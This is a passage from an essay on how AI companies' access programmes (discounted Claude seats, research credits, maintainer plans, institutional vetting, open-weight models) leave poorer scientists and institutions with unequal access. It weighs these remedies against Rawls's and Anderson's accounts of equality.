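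Shared benefits are less dependable in biology. A drug that an approved laboratory discovers with Mythos could eventually treat patients anywhere, but only if they can afford it. Indonesia raised the same concern about affordability when it stopped sharing flu viruses.

Another reply is that excluded users still have capable models. Fable's fallback may be good enough for a literature review or a statistical analysis. But a weaker model helps less when it has similar safeguards, and for a protein designer the safeguards may matter more than the difference in capability.

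The reply also applies better to Anthropic than to OpenAI. The September post describes asking OpenAI's Codex to show whatever part of its answer was allowed, and getting the same notice again.

### What the remedies leave closed

The companies have tried several ways of widening access, and researchers have proposed others.

| Remedy | Who gains most | What it leaves closed |
|---|---|---|
| Free and discounted seats | Laboratories at universities and nonprofit institutes | Anthropic's strongest models for professional biology |
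| Research credits | Scientists whose projects a company selects | The same, apart from possible exemptions |
| Free plans for maintainers | Maintainers of popular open-source projects | Writing exploits and other high-risk security work |
| Verification through institutions or regional bodies | Scientists whose institutions have no contract with a developer | Nothing in principle, for the people it approves |
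| Open-weight models | Anyone with suitable computers | Whatever only the leading closed models can do |

In August Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists around the world a year of free or discounted access to Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a verified group can have up to 25 seats. Standard seats are free instead of $20 a month, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month instead of $100. A six-person laboratory with premium seats would pay $90 a month for the first year and, at current regular prices, $600 a month after that. A poor laboratory that had reorganised its work around Claude might then have to give it up.

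The free seats are worth less than they may sound, since 10,000 standard seats cost $2.4 million a year at the regular price. By comparison, Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a $150 million commitment over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US federal programme to speed up science with AI. This comparison leaves out the company's research credits, which also go to scientists abroad, but it suggests that American science gets much of Anthropic's support.

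Those credits come from the AI for Science programme, which has supported hundreds of projects since May 2025. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) lists 20 partners from around the world. Any researcher can apply, so the credits can help people who don't lead a laboratory. Under the programme's rules, Anthropic assesses each application for biosecurity risks, and its decisions are final.

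The seats and credits normally leave the biology safeguards in place. Anthropic said when it offered grants for rare disease research that recipients could use Opus or other public models approved for biology, and that projects likely to run into its classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Exemptions could help a good deal, because Anthropic would already have examined the project. It could go further and count a successful biosecurity assessment towards an application to use Mythos, so that a small laboratory didn't have to make its case twice.

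Maintainers can apply for a separate free plan. When Willison (2026) listed its conditions in February, an applicant had to be a main maintainer of a project with at least 5,000 stars (users' likes) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a million monthly downloads from NPM, a library of JavaScript code. The plan lasted six months and was open to up to 10,000 people. daily.dev valued it at about $1,200 per person and described a rival plan from OpenAI with looser conditions. It also suggested that both companies hoped to win over developers whose code much of the industry uses.

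Popularity is a crude measure of how much a project matters, because thousands of products may depend on a library that hardly anyone has starred. Anthropic invited maintainers of such projects to apply anyway, but its terms let it reject anyone at its sole discretion, and it does not notify unsuccessful applicants. A maintainer could wait for months without knowing whether to look for help elsewhere.

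Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security has a different limit, which is that a project needs people before it can use the credits ("credits are not maintainers", in the words of The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). European projects had more to do from 11 September, when new EU rules began requiring some organisations that support open-source software to report flaws that attackers are actively using.

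Companies can also improve protection without widening access to the model. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. As with Claude Security, customers would get the results without being able to prompt the model. For a hospital without security specialists, this may be more useful than direct access. These products still cost money, though, and they don't give the hospital any say in the rules.

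More people could use the strongest biology abilities if institutions vetted them. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a three-tier system for protein design tools in which research institutions vouch for their scientists and users' activity is monitored. Under such a scheme, the Taiwanese university could vouch for its virologist without buying an account for everyone. A regional body could do the same for universities that an American company knows little about, and every developer could accept its decisions.

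This would require the companies to trust the body, and hostile governments might press it to approve their weapons scientists. The US government might also reject its judgements. Independent scientists would still need another route, such as the yearly check that the immunology student suggested on the forum, which would combine a background check with proof of training, grants or publications. The student admitted that background checks would be easier for Americans than for colleagues abroad.

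A laboratory in Brazil could use an open-weight model without approval, but it would need computers powerful enough to run the model, which would be some months behind the best closed ones. If a developer closed that gap by publishing a model as capable as Mythos 5.2, attackers could also use it against the countries with the weakest defences.

### Fair shares and equal standing

Whether better access would be enough depends partly on what someone thinks equality is for.

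In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle, under which inequalities in wealth and position are just only if they benefit the least advantaged people as much as possible. Rawls meant this for the basic institutions of a single society, so applying it to a company's users around the world goes beyond what he intended, though later philosophers have extended it across borders.

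The invented scores below show how the principle would rank four access rules. Each score combines what a laboratory gains from AI with how well the rule protects it from misuse.

| Rule | Rich laboratory | Poor laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company uses the model | 10 | 4 |
| Only organisations with a contract can apply | 20 | 5 |
| Individuals and small laboratories can apply too | 18 | 9 |
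| The company publishes the model's files | 12 | 3 |

The difference principle favours letting individuals and small laboratories apply, because the poor laboratory does best under that rule. It also favours the contract rule over keeping the model from everyone, because the poor laboratory still gains a little, perhaps from discoveries that the rich one publishes, even though the gap between them grows from 6 to 15. Open release comes last only because its score includes an assumption that misuse would hurt the poor laboratory badly. Someone who thought the restrictions prevented little misuse might put open release first.

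Wider access could satisfy a critic who reasons this way, provided it helped the worst-off laboratories as much as any workable rule could. Most of the forum writers seem to want something like this. The immunology student asked for a fair way to qualify but did not ask to help write the rules.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues instead that equality is mainly about how people relate to each other. Equals don't live at one another's mercy, and they can expect others to justify the rules they have to follow. People may have different amounts of many things, as long as everyone has enough to take part in society as an equal.

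On this view, ENISA's problem in June was its lack of say over its access, as well as the loss of a useful model. The agency serves a rich union of 27 countries, but a letter from an American official was enough to end its access, and it had no right to a hearing. A free, newer model would not have changed that. A virologist with free access is in a similar position if Anthropic can withdraw it on suspicion and nobody outside the company can review the decision.

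Anderson's view can also be compatible with some unequal access. Suppose a body that included scientists from Brazil and Taiwan set the rules, explained them and heard appeals. A virologist it refused would have no more access than today, but the body would have treated her as someone entitled to reasons. The dispute over flu viruses involved both kinds of equality, because the countries that supplied the viruses could have received a share of the vaccines and still had no vote on who could read the H5N1 papers.

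Giving people a say in the rules is harder than giving them free access. If every government had an equal vote on biology safeguards, some votes would go to states that probably run weapons programmes. Scientists and patients could be represented without giving their governments a veto, but someone would have to choose the representatives, and the people left out could object to that choice too.
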